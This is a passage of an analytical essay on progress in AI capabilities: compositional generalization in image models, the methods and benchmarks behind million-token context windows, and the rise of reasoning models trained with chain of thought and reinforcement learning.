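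For images, this counts as a new architecture, though it builds on a kind of network already used for text. It is less clear that the new architecture was necessary. Imagen 3 was still a diffusion model, and by Alexander's count it had already passed three of the five prompts. GPT-4o was more reliable, getting all five right on the first try. Alexander was right that a better language model would help but too optimistic about how many months it would take, and Vitor was wrong about how hard these five scenes were.

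In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that the model had mastered composition. The five prompts had been public for three years and could have ended up in the training data. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a stage with characters including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed all four times. Leaked prompts can't fully explain the model's success, though, because by Marcus's own account it correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held up a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Alexander also reported a failure on a prompt that combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a set headline, a raven and a key.

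Later systems handled some of the counterexamples. In June 2025, Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Google's new Imagen 4 had failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Ten months later, Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle. One picture that somebody chose to share is little evidence of the failure rate, but the scene is more complicated than the one Imagen 4 failed to draw.

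### Unseen combinations in 2025

Controlled experiments with vision models have been less encouraging. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 models to name the attributes of objects in pictures, such as shape, size and color. Nearly all were perfect on familiar combinations. Accuracy fell sharply in a strict version of the test, where a new object might share only one attribute with the most similar object in training. More training had helped on COGS, but here even up to 240 times as much didn't help. Models first trained on a large general image collection usually did worse than models trained from scratch.

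A change of design did help. The table shows accuracy in percent on new combinations in four of the six datasets, for a standard network called ResNet-18 and two modified versions:

| Version | I-RAVEN | CLEVR | MPI3D | Cars3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.3 | 24.7 | 41.6 | 33.9 |
| Separate first layer for each attribute | 66.2 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 43.9 |
| Separate network for each attribute | 76.1 | 54.0 | 70.8 | 46.7 |

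Giving each attribute its own first layer adds at most 16% to the size of the network, so most of the benefit on I-RAVEN and all of it on CLEVR came from a small component change. But someone has to list the attributes in advance and label them in the training pictures, which is possible for colored shapes but much harder for photographs.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the training data instead. They changed how many colors, shapes and other values there were, how many combinations of them the network saw, and how many pictures it saw of each combination. More pictures of the same combinations didn't improve accuracy on new ones, but more values and more combinations did. They also proved that if the network's vector for a red square is a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square", and likewise for other combinations,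 then seeing each color and each shape in just two combinations is enough for it to recognize all the rest. Two widely used pre-trained models, DINO and CLIP, had this structure only partly, and their accuracy on new combinations was above chance but far from perfect.

The right internal structure may not be enough either. Camposampiero and colleagues cite recent work in which networks had compositional representations but still failed on new combinations, because they had memorized examples or found shortcuts. These failures are compatible with McCoy and colleagues' finding that language models do use such structure on the tasks they examined, but they mean that finding the structure inside a network can't replace testing its behavior.

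### How far the gap has closed

The answer differs from test to test. On COGS, poor settings caused much of the weakness, and the claim that Transformers lacked the necessary structure lasted only seven months in its original form. SCAN revealed a real failure, which a workaround almost eliminated. On CFQ's hard splits, neither better settings nor more data closed the gap, so poor tuning can't explain all of it. In pictures, the scenes that were hard in 2022 are now easy, and models now fail on scenes with more objects or stranger ones.

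The breadth of the training data probably explains much of this pattern. Lake and Baroni's networks needed more than eight combinations with "jump" before they could handle most of the others, and the vision models of Uselis and colleagues also improved with the variety of their training data rather than the amount. Commercial models train on such a wide range of material that few requests are entirely new to them. Failures should then be most common where examples are rare, as with five-legged dogs. Even LAION-400M, a collection of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, has few or no examples of combinations as simple as "melted apple".

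If that is right, a low score from a small network trained on one artificial dataset is weak evidence about what products will be able to do. It is also hard to infer from a high score on familiar kinds of scenes that a model can combine anything with anything. One test will be Marcus's prediction that people will still easily find failures of composition at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models.

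## Long context: from two thousand tokens to a million

More varied training data helps a model handle new combinations of words, but not text that doesn't fit in its context window. GPT-3 in 2020 and Meta's first LLaMA models in early 2023 accepted up to 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a million tokens in early 2024, and Meta has since advertised ten million for Llama 4, as Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) recounts.

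Three weaknesses had kept context windows short or made long ones less useful. First, a network trained on 2,048 positions has never processed position 2,049. Engineers largely solved this problem over a few months in 2023. Second, the computing resources needed for attention grow with the square of the text's length. Engineers have cut them many times over without changing how they grow. Third, a model that accepts a long document may still overlook what is in it, and this problem remains.

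### Positions outside the training range

Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. In LLaMA, the fastest of the 64 pairs turns 57 degrees per token, while the slowest turns about 14 degrees over the whole 2,048-token window. By token 8,192 the slowest pair would have turned 54 degrees, an angle it never reached in training.

Chen, Wong and colleagues at Meta found a simple way around this, which they described in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023). Their method squeezes the new positions into the old range:

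$$p' = p \cdot \frac{L}{L'}$$

Here $L$ is the training length and $L'$ is the new length. To extend the context from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the method divides every position by four, so position 6,000 becomes 1,500 and position 6,001 becomes 1,500.25. An angle can take any value, so the fractions cause no trouble.

The network does have to adapt to tokens that seem four times closer together. This took no more than 1,000 training steps in models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, with windows of up to 32,768 tokens. When tested on finding a random number hidden in a long text, the models with interpolation could use their whole new window after 200 steps. Without interpolation, more than 10,000 steps of further training on long texts extended the smallest model's usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

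A hobbyist called kaiokendev had the same idea independently and published it days before Meta did. Dividing all positions by four also makes neighboring tokens harder to tell apart, because the fastest pair then turns only 14 degrees from one token to the next. The fast pairs don't need to be slowed, since they already went through every angle many times in training. Within days of Meta's paper, a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed slowing the slow pairs a lot and the fast ones hardly at all. This extended LLaMA's context past 8,000 tokens with no retraining and little loss of quality.

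Bowen Peng, who ran the bloc97 account, and three co-authors developed the idea into *YaRN*, released at the end of August 2023. YaRN sorts the pairs by how many full turns each makes within the original window. It leaves a pair unchanged if it makes more than 32 turns, interpolates it fully if it makes less than one, and blends the two treatments in between. It also multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows slowly with the stretch, about 1.3 for a fourfold one. This sharpens attention, which partly offsets its being spread over more tokens. YaRN needed about a tenth as many training tokens as earlier methods and extended Llama 2's context to 128,000 tokens. It is still in use. Chroma, for example, used it in 2025 to stretch Alibaba's Qwen models from 32,768 tokens to 131,072 for testing.

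A component change and a little extra training closed this gap. YaRN came out about ten weeks after the first hobbyist post, and Llama 3.1, with its 128,000-token window, came out 13 months after that post, in July 2024. But an observer who relied on publications would have had no warning of the first long-context product. Anthropic began offering a 100,000-token window in May 2023, a month before anyone published position interpolation, and didn't explain how it worked.

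The experiments on length generalization would also have been a poor guide to which encoding developers would use. Rotary encoding did badly in several of them, but developers kept and repaired it because their models already used it. They also trained on increasingly long texts. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the length grew from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million.

### The same attention with less traffic

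A company can train a model on a million tokens at a time only if it can afford the computation. In each layer, one attention unit makes about 2 million comparisons for 2,048 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens, about 240,000 times as many.

The first big saving left this number unchanged. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) noticed that graphics processors spent much of their time moving data instead of calculating. The usual program computed a table with a score for every pair of tokens, which for a million tokens would have a trillion entries. It wrote the table to the processor's main memory, read it back to turn the scores into weights, then wrote the weights out and read them back.

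FlashAttention works on small blocks that fit into the processor's fastest memory. The difficulty is that each weight depends on the sum over all the scores, which the program doesn't know until it has seen the last block. So it keeps two running totals, adds each block to them, and divides only at the end:

$$z = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

In Jiang's example, "the cat sat", the three words have scores of 1, 0 and 1 and values of [2, 0], [0, 2] and [1, 1]. After two words, the upper total is [5.44, 2] and the lower one is 3.72. The third word raises them to [8.15, 4.72] and 6.44, and dividing gives about [1.27, 0.73], which matches the earlier result apart from rounding. The program can discard each score once it has updated the totals, so the memory it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

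Dao, Fu and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast this way, on texts of only about 1,000 tokens. FlashAttention gives the same result as standard attention, so a developer can use it with an existing model without retraining. It barely counts as a component change, since the network stays the same. Yet without something like it, the long windows of the following years would have taken far more time and memory.

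### Smaller notes on each token

When the model writes an answer, the bottleneck is memory instead. For each new token, it needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones, which it stores in the key-value cache. In one common set-up, all the attention units in a layer share eight sets of keys and values. Each key and each value consists of 128 two-byte numbers, so each token takes up 4,096 bytes per layer. With this set-up, a model with 61 layers, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would need about 250 gigabytes for a million tokens, more than three 80-gigabyte graphics processors can hold. If each of the 128 attention units in a layer had its own keys and values, the cache would need about 4,000 gigabytes.

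Noam Shazeer, one of the Transformer's inventors, proposed in 2019 that all the attention heads in a layer share a single set of keys and values. In 2023, Google researchers introduced grouped-query attention, a compromise that uses several sets, and showed that they could convert an existing model with 5% of its original training computation. DeepSeek's V2, released in 2024, instead stores one short vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it, which made the cache 93% smaller than in the company's previous model.

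These methods all keep something for every token. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that merges tokens as well, in two kinds of layer that mostly alternate. The numbers are for the larger version, V4-Pro:

| | Compressed sparse attention | Heavily compressed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per stored entry | 4 | 128 |
| Entries for a million tokens | 250,000 | about 7,800 |
| Entries each new token uses | the 1,024 most relevant | all |

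Each entry is a weighted average of its tokens' vectors, with weights that depend on the tokens, and serves as both key and value. In the sparse layers, a small scoring network called the indexer first rates all the entries, and full attention uses only the 1,024 highest-rated. Averaging loses detail, so both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per new token as its predecessor V3.2 and a tenth of the cache, even though it uses more parameters at a time. Its cache is about 2% of the size of the cache in the common set-up above, or roughly 5 gigabytes. But the total computation still grows with the square of the length, because the indexer has to rate a quarter of a million entries for every new token, and twice as many if the text is twice as long. DeepSeek has cut the computation for each comparison and reduced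 the number of comparisons by a large constant factor. This is enough for a company that wants to sell a million-token window, but it wouldn't be enough for a billion tokens.

### Where the Transformer ends

DeepSeek-AI calls its design a "hybrid attention architecture" and also writes that V4 retains the Transformer. Both descriptions are reasonable. The need to train from the start doesn't settle whether the design is a small change or a new architecture, because DeepSeek had added an earlier form of sparse attention to an existing model, V3.1, by training it a little further. V4's attention was part of the design from the beginning, but the model still trained with ordinary dense attention for its first trillion tokens before switching to sparse attention.

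A more useful test is whether a token can still look up a particular earlier passage in a store that grows with the text. In V4 it can, with some loss of detail, so compressed and sparse attention count here as component changes. Mamba counts as a new architecture because it keeps a running summary of fixed size, which can't hold everything in a long enough text.

Nvidia researchers measured the consequences in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024), using models with eight billion parameters. The pure Mamba models matched the Transformer on many tasks but lagged when they had to copy from their input, such as when giving one person's number after reading a phone book. A hybrid that kept attention in only about 7% of its layers did better than the Transformer on all 12 standard tests.

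Companies have had mixed experiences with hybrids. The Chinese company MiniMax built large models in which seven of every eight attention layers used a method that needs less computation and keeps a fixed-size summary. In October 2025 it went back to full attention for its M2 model, explaining that the hybrids did fine on standard tests but were weaker at multi-step reasoning when scaled up. Alibaba and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, instead adopted hybrids, releasing models with full attention in only a quarter of the layers.

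Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens, including several of these. The scores are out of 100:

| Model | Attention | Up to 128,000 tokens | Up to a million | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | compressed and sparse | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (reasoning) | hybrid | 71.0 | 54.4 | 23% |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | full | 47.6 | 33.9 | 29% |
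| Qwen3-Next-80B | hybrid | 44.6 | 28.8 | 35% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | hybrid | 42.4 | 33.1 | 22% |

The average loss over all 26 models was 24%, so hybrids don't stand out in either direction. The hybrid Kimi-Linear scored 63.5 on artificial tasks, such as finding and counting facts, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, against 43.1 for the much larger Kimi-K2. On realistic questions about long documents, Kimi-Linear scored 29.4, the lowest of all the models. But it is a small model that doesn't reason before answering, so the table doesn't show whether its attention contributed to the low score.

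By 2026 a hybrid could therefore come close to the best open models. Skarupke said in January that the big models weren't really using such alternatives. That was out of date within weeks, when Alibaba released Qwen3.5, a hybrid. But these hybrids still used some full attention, and products had already gained long context windows without using hybrids.

### Overlooking what is in the window

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models use the text in their context window. Models were given a question and 20 short documents, one of which contained the answer, and the position of that document was varied. GPT-3.5 was right 75.8% of the time when it came first, 63.2% when it came last, and 53.8% when it was tenth. With no documents at all, GPT-3.5 scored 56.1%, slightly better than when the answer was in the middle.

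Developers soon advertised near-perfect scores on a test called needle in a haystack, in which a model has to find one out-of-place sentence in a long text. The question usually shares words with that sentence, which makes the test easier than it sounds. In July 2025 Chroma tested 18 models on harder versions, keeping the task the same while varying the amount of surrounding text. Performance declined as the text grew longer, an effect Chroma called "context rot".

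In one test, the models had to find the best writing advice the narrator had got from a college classmate, and the needle contained the answer, which was to write every week. Accuracy fell faster as the text grew when the needle's wording was less similar to the question, even though the better models could match the same pairs in short texts. Adding a decoy, such as the best tip from a college professor, also lowered accuracy. Four decoys lowered it more than one, and the effect increased with length. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

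In Chroma's tests, which tried 11 needle positions, the position no longer made a notable difference. The dip in the middle had disappeared, at least on this task, but performance still declined as inputs got longer. Chroma makes search software that picks out relevant passages for AI models, so it benefits if customers believe that long inputs are unreliable. But it published its code, and its test design addresses a problem in many other tests, where longer inputs also make the task harder.

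### The jump of February 2026

Developers now often use a harder test, MRCR v2. The model reads a long conversation in which a user makes many similar requests, and must then reproduce one of the replies, for example the fourth poem about a given topic. In the hardest version, eight requests are identical, so the model has to count them as well as find them. The score measures how closely the model's answer matches the original reply.

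When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported a score of 76% at a million tokens, against 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was four months older. It called this "a qualitative shift" in how much context a model can use. The fuller results are in the model's system card, where Anthropic also lists rival models, mostly tested by an outside group:

| Model | 128,000 to 256,000 tokens | 512,000 to a million tokens |
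|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.9 | not listed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9 | 78.3 |

The 78.3 comes from a run with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning, and the 76 from one at the highest effort setting.

The improvement was real, since Opus 4.6 also scored more than twice as high as the best rival at the greater length. But the headline comparison with Sonnet 4.5 exaggerates it. Sonnet is a smaller type of model than Opus, and no earlier Opus had a million-token window. Sonnet 4.5 was also unusually bad at this task. It did even worse on the shorter texts, so length can't have been its main difficulty.

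The gains were much smaller on GraphWalks, a test in which a model must follow links through a huge network of meaningless codes. Opus 4.6 scored 71.1 at finding the codes that link directly to a given one, compared with Sonnet's 50.2. At finding all codes a set number of steps away, it scored 41.2, compared with 25.6. Models had become fairly reliable at finding a passage in a million tokens, but not at reasoning across the whole text.

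### A successor that scored lower

The next version, Opus 4.7, lost most of the gain. It scored 59.2% at up to 256,000 tokens and 32.2% at a million, according to figures from Anthropic's system card that a developer collected in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi suggests that this may be because Opus 4.6 had relied on a very large reasoning budget that Opus 4.7 doesn't support.

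Opus 4.7 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on another long-context test, the harder GraphWalks task. It scored 58.6% at 256,000 to a million tokens, compared with 41.2% for Opus 4.6 at a million, though the two sets of problems may differ. A customer on Anthropic's launch page, *Claude Opus 4.7*, also praised the model for the most consistent long-context performance in the customer's own research tests. Long-context performance can evidently drop sharply on one test and rise on another between two versions of the same product, so a single MRCR score is weak evidence of usable context in general.

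In DeepSeek's tests, written reasoning raised V4-Pro's score on MRCR at a million tokens from 44.7 to 83.5, and its score on CorpusQA, a test closer to real use, from 35.6 to 62.0. Accuracy on MRCR was stable up to 128,000 tokens and then began to fall. DeepSeek also measured Opus 4.6 at 92.9 on MRCR and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.3. Anthropic had reported only 76 to 78 for its own model, so the two companies must have run the test differently, and their numbers aren't directly comparable.

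### Cliffs after 128,000 tokens

ATLAS has the advantage of testing all the models under the same rules. Huang and colleagues used eight lengths, each twice the one before, and tasks that included MRCR, GraphWalks, questions about code and learning from examples in the prompt. They summarized each task by the area under its curve of scores across lengths, so the range above 512,000 tokens counts for about half of each million-token result.

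Most models declined gradually up to 128,000 tokens, but some dropped sharply beyond that. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 66.4 at 128,000 tokens to 54.4 at 256,000, and the score of GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, fell from 30.1 to 7.0. The test itself caused part of this, because its software cut the middle out of any text longer than a model's window, along with any answer there. Opus 4.5 accepted only 200,000 tokens, so its drop was mostly due to this cut.

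The same explanation doesn't apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accepts a million tokens. Its retrieval score on MRCR fell from 85.0 over lengths up to 128,000 tokens to 49.7 over the full range, while its score for learning from examples stayed at 98.3. GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern, and in most models scores on code questions fell less than retrieval scores. A company that tested only one of these abilities could easily misjudge the others.

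Opus 4.6 lost the least, 8.5% of its overall score between the two ranges, while GLM-4.7 lost 60.5%. Models that reason before answering generally lost less. Of the 15 reasoning models tested, 11 lost under a quarter, whereas the models that don't reason first lost 20% to 60%. Huang and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, because the reasoning models also differ in their training and data.

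Some products avoid the problem by keeping the context short. For a test of difficult web searches, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 summarize its own notes whenever they reached 50,000 tokens, a small fraction of its window, and continue from the summary. This let the model work through as many as ten million tokens in total, which helped a lot on very hard questions. Splitting the search among several copies of the model, each with a 200,000-token window, raised the score by another 2.8 points, to 86.6%. These workarounds suit searches better than tasks in which any detail might matter later.

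### What caused the jump

Anthropic published the February 2026 scores without explaining what had changed. DeepSeek's results confirm that reasoning can nearly double an MRCR score, but room to reason can't be the whole cause of Opus 4.6's improvement, because Sonnet 4.5 had the same budget of 64,000 reasoning tokens when it scored 18.5. Something must have made Opus 4.6 much better at using that budget.

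One possible explanation is a new training stage, reinforcement learning on very long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software built for this, with inputs of up to a million tokens. Opus 4.6 may also have had a different form of attention, more long documents in its training data or simply more parameters. Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered, and the same is true of other closed models. Meta's *Muse Spark* page now includes MRCR at up to a million tokens among its standard comparisons. However, *Meta Sparks A Price War*, a review of Muse Spark 1.1, lists that version's architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

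The public record before February 2026 gave little sign of the improvement to come. The best earlier model in Anthropic's table scored 32.6 at a million tokens, and no published method looked likely to double that. Within months, DeepSeek had released an open model in the same range as Anthropic's new one, with a detailed account of how it was built.

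## Multi-step reasoning and unfamiliar puzzles

Written reasoning, which nearly doubled DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score at finding passages in a million tokens, was first used to overcome an older weakness, the fixed number of sequential steps in a forward pass. Researchers had models write out their intermediate steps, and companies later trained models to do this well. Within two years of the release of the first model trained this way, the leading models could solve the unfamiliar puzzles that many people had cited as evidence that language models can't reason.

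### The limit of a single pass

Suppose five colored cups stand in a row, and the task is to say where each one ends up after a list of instructions such as "swap the first and third cups". A person keeps the current order in mind and updates it after each instruction. Researchers call this state tracking, and it is also needed to work out what a computer program will do.

In parity, the simplest case, the order of the bits doesn't matter, so a network can count all the ones at once. Order does matter with five cups, but a network can still save time by merging instructions in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. A list of $n$ instructions takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, or 10 for a thousand instructions and 20 for a million. A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore merge only lists up to a certain length.

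*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) formalizes this intuition by proving that a Transformer answering in one pass, with numbers of limited precision, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if they have enough simple gates that can count. The cup task lies outside TC⁰, and so beyond such a Transformer, if two classes of problems are different. Most theorists believe they are, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, still places essentially all known results for one-pass Transformers inside TC⁰.

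The limit is a side effect of dropping recurrence in 2017 to make training parallel. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* argues that any equally parallel network would probably have similar limits.

However, the theorem concerns lists that grow without limit. If each round of merging took three layers, a 60-layer network could still handle a million instructions. When a large model fails on a list of 30 instructions, the more likely reason is that it never learned the solution during training, as with multiplication.

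### What written steps add

A model that can write may put down the order of the cups after every instruction. Each forward pass then only has to read the latest order and apply one more instruction. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from different amounts of writing. The limits in the table depend on standard conjectures about complexity classes:

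| Tokens written for an input of length $n$ | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | At most slightly more; it still can't decide whether a network of one-way streets connects two places |
| About $n$ | Track any system with a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| About $n^2$ | Solve the street problem |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

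The proof shows that a Transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. Each written token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at the machine's current place on the tape, the network has to add up all the past moves and look for the last time the machine was there. But attention computes averages instead of sums. If the machine is at place 3, the average is 3/10 at the tenth token but 3/20 at the twentieth, so the two values don't match even though the place is the same.

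Merrill and Sabharwal's solution uses layer normalization, which rescales vectors to a standard length. The network pairs each average with one divided by the token's position, which gives (0.3, 0.1) at the tenth token and (0.15, 0.05) at the twentieth. These vectors point in the same direction, so they become identical after rescaling. In general, with $q$ as the place on the tape and $i$ as the token's position,

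$$\phi(x, y) = \mathrm{layernorm}(x,\, y,\, -x,\, -y), \qquad \phi\!\left(\frac{q}{i}, \frac{1}{i}\right) = \phi(q, 1)$$

The construction assumes an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified normalization, and it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) provide more direct evidence. Writing out steps greatly improved accuracy at combining rearrangements and on other tasks that are hard to compute in parallel, especially in networks with few layers.

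### One range of values in recurrent networks

Because Mamba and similar networks keep a running summary, one might expect them to be good at state tracking. In fact they failed even at parity. To make training fast, their designers kept the update of the summary linear, which allows a computer to process many tokens in parallel. For a summary consisting of one number, the update is

$$h_t = a(x_t)\, h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

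In the usual designs $a$ lies between 0 and 1, so old information can fade but never change sign. On a long run of ones, $h$ then settles or keeps growing, and at finite precision the network can no longer distinguish odd counts from even ones. Sarrof and colleagues identified this cause in 2024. Later that year, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues extended the proof to more networks in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* and tested the remedy, which is to let $a$ range from −1 to 1. The network can then track parity if each one sets $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, which switches $h$ between 0 and 1, and each zero sets $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which leaves $h$ unchanged.

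In Mamba, the change replaces a value $s$ with $2s - 1$ and requires no extra computation. Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 40 items and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the change raised Mamba's parity score from 0 to 1. It raised the score of DeltaNet, a related network whose update can also mix the numbers in its summary, from 0.02 to 1. On arithmetic with remainders, DeltaNet rose from 0.31 to 0.97, but Mamba only from 0.10 to 0.24. Each score is the best of three runs.

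With the wider range, a single-layer DeltaNet learned the cup task when every instruction swapped just two cups. When the instructions could be any rearrangement, every version's accuracy fell to zero before 30 instructions. Grazzi and colleagues also trained language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with the change. DeltaNet became slightly better at predicting code and mathematics, though the largest model's average on standard tests was 52.4 with the change and 53.1 without it. A very small component change had repaired a failure that had seemed to be a property of the whole family, but writing out steps mattered far more for commercial models.

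### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In late 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models to write out their intermediate steps in a "scratchpad" when adding long numbers or predicting what a program would do. Two months later Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that this training wasn't necessary. Their method, chain-of-thought prompting, put eight worked examples in the prompt and raised the PaLM model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%. It helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

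In May 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples as well. They added "Let's think step by step" to each question, and a version of GPT-3 went from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on an easier set of problems. The model was unchanged, so earlier tests had badly underestimated it.

Prompted reasoning was still unreliable, because the models had not been trained to notice a mistake and start again. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI puzzles, describes how OpenAI turned techniques that outside researchers had built around models into an internal project and then a product, o1. The project was called Q* and later Strawberry. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

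OpenAI gave few details of the training. DeepSeek published its own recipe in January 2025, together with the model R1. The simplest version, R1-Zero, worked as follows:

1. The developers start with V3 after pre-training and give it problems that a program can check, such as mathematics with a definite answer or code with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem, each with its reasoning first and the answer last.
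3. The program rewards correct answers and the right layout. Nobody grades the reasoning itself.
4. Each attempt's reward $r_i$ is compared with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

5. The training algorithm makes every token in attempts with a positive $A_i$ a little more probable and every token in the others a little less probable. The cycle then repeats thousands of times.

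If one attempt in four is right, it scores 1.73 and each wrong attempt scores −0.58. If all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore works only on problems the model already solves occasionally, which may be one reason it became popular only after pre-training had produced strong models.

R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning grew much longer, and it began to recheck its work although no one had shown it how. But its reasoning also mixed languages and was hard to read, so for R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples and then used reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had the resulting model write hundreds of thousands of good solutions, retrained V3 on these and other material, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

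### Measuring the gain

In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated what this new training stage was worth as a compute-equivalent gain. It took models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve $f$ that gives the benchmark score for each amount of pre-training computation. It then read off the computation at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score $s$, and divided this by the computation $C$ that the ordinary model had used:

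$$\text{gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(s)}{C}$$

For o1 and GPT-4o, the gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Epoch AI also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and estimated a gain of about 10, with values ranging from 1 to 100. It attributed roughly half of Claude's gain to training and half to letting the model write more before answering.

Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. Companies don't disclose which ordinary model a reasoning model came from, so the pairs are partly guesses. The calculation also leaves out other improvements in pre-training and the cost of using the model. Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers 10 to 20 times as long, so a user who pays per token would gain less than the tenfold figure suggests.

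The benefit varied by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks showed essentially no improvement, including one on guessing where a photograph was taken. Most others improved by more than five points. Performance in mathematics improved a lot, perhaps because answers are easy to check and developers work hard on it. Epoch AI thought the gain was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. But Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 77 for the Transformer over an LSTM concerns how well models predict text, so we can't tell from the two numbers which gain was larger.

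### Small change or new paradigm

People who consider this a small change can point out that the network stayed the same. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it examined probably took less than 20% more training computation than their ordinary counterparts. Chain of thought had been public for more than two and a half years when o1 came out, reinforcement learning was decades old, and DeepSeek matched much of o1's performance four months after the o1 preview.

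ARC Prize (2025) took the opposite view and called reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs". Until then, developers had improved models mainly by making pre-training larger. Now they could also get better answers by using more computation when the model runs. The theory gives this view some support, since a Transformer that writes steps can solve problems that are believed impossible for the same Transformer in one pass. Scale alone also hasn't matched reasoning systems on the puzzles from 2019, where *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest models without reasoning still did poorly as of March 2026.

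The two sides agree on most of the facts, but one is judging the change to the design and the other is judging the effects of that change. Anyone who expected reasoning to improve only once the Transformer had a successor would have been surprised.

### Stacking blocks under strange names

The block-stacking problems that counted against language models in 2024 are called Blocksworld. The model gets a starting arrangement and a goal, and must list moves such as picking up the red block and stacking it on the blue one. A conventional planning program solves these problems in a fraction of a second. The obfuscated version keeps the same rules but replaces the names of the moves with misleading words, so a model can't rely on descriptions of block stacking it has seen before.

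Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University, who had devised the test, tried o1-preview on it in September 2024:

| Model | Ordinary names | Obfuscated names |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier language model | 62.6% | under 5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The score on the obfuscated problems matters most, because earlier scores on them had stayed near zero through every increase in scale. The new score was still only about half, and o1-preview solved less than a quarter of a set of ordinary problems that needed 20 or more moves.

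The test may have exaggerated the original weakness. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* notes that some of the disguises break the rules of English, for example by having one object "feast" another, and that others use random strings that people could hardly follow. It also reports another explanation for the weakness, from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, that small errors compound over a long plan. At 95% accuracy per step, a model completes only 46% of 15-step plans.

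### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, nine months after o1, *The Illusion of Thinking* revived the doubt. In this paper, Apple researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.

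On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely beyond a certain size. As the reasoning models approached that size, they began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm didn't help. The Apple researchers concluded that such models have a basic limit and don't develop general problem-solving skills.

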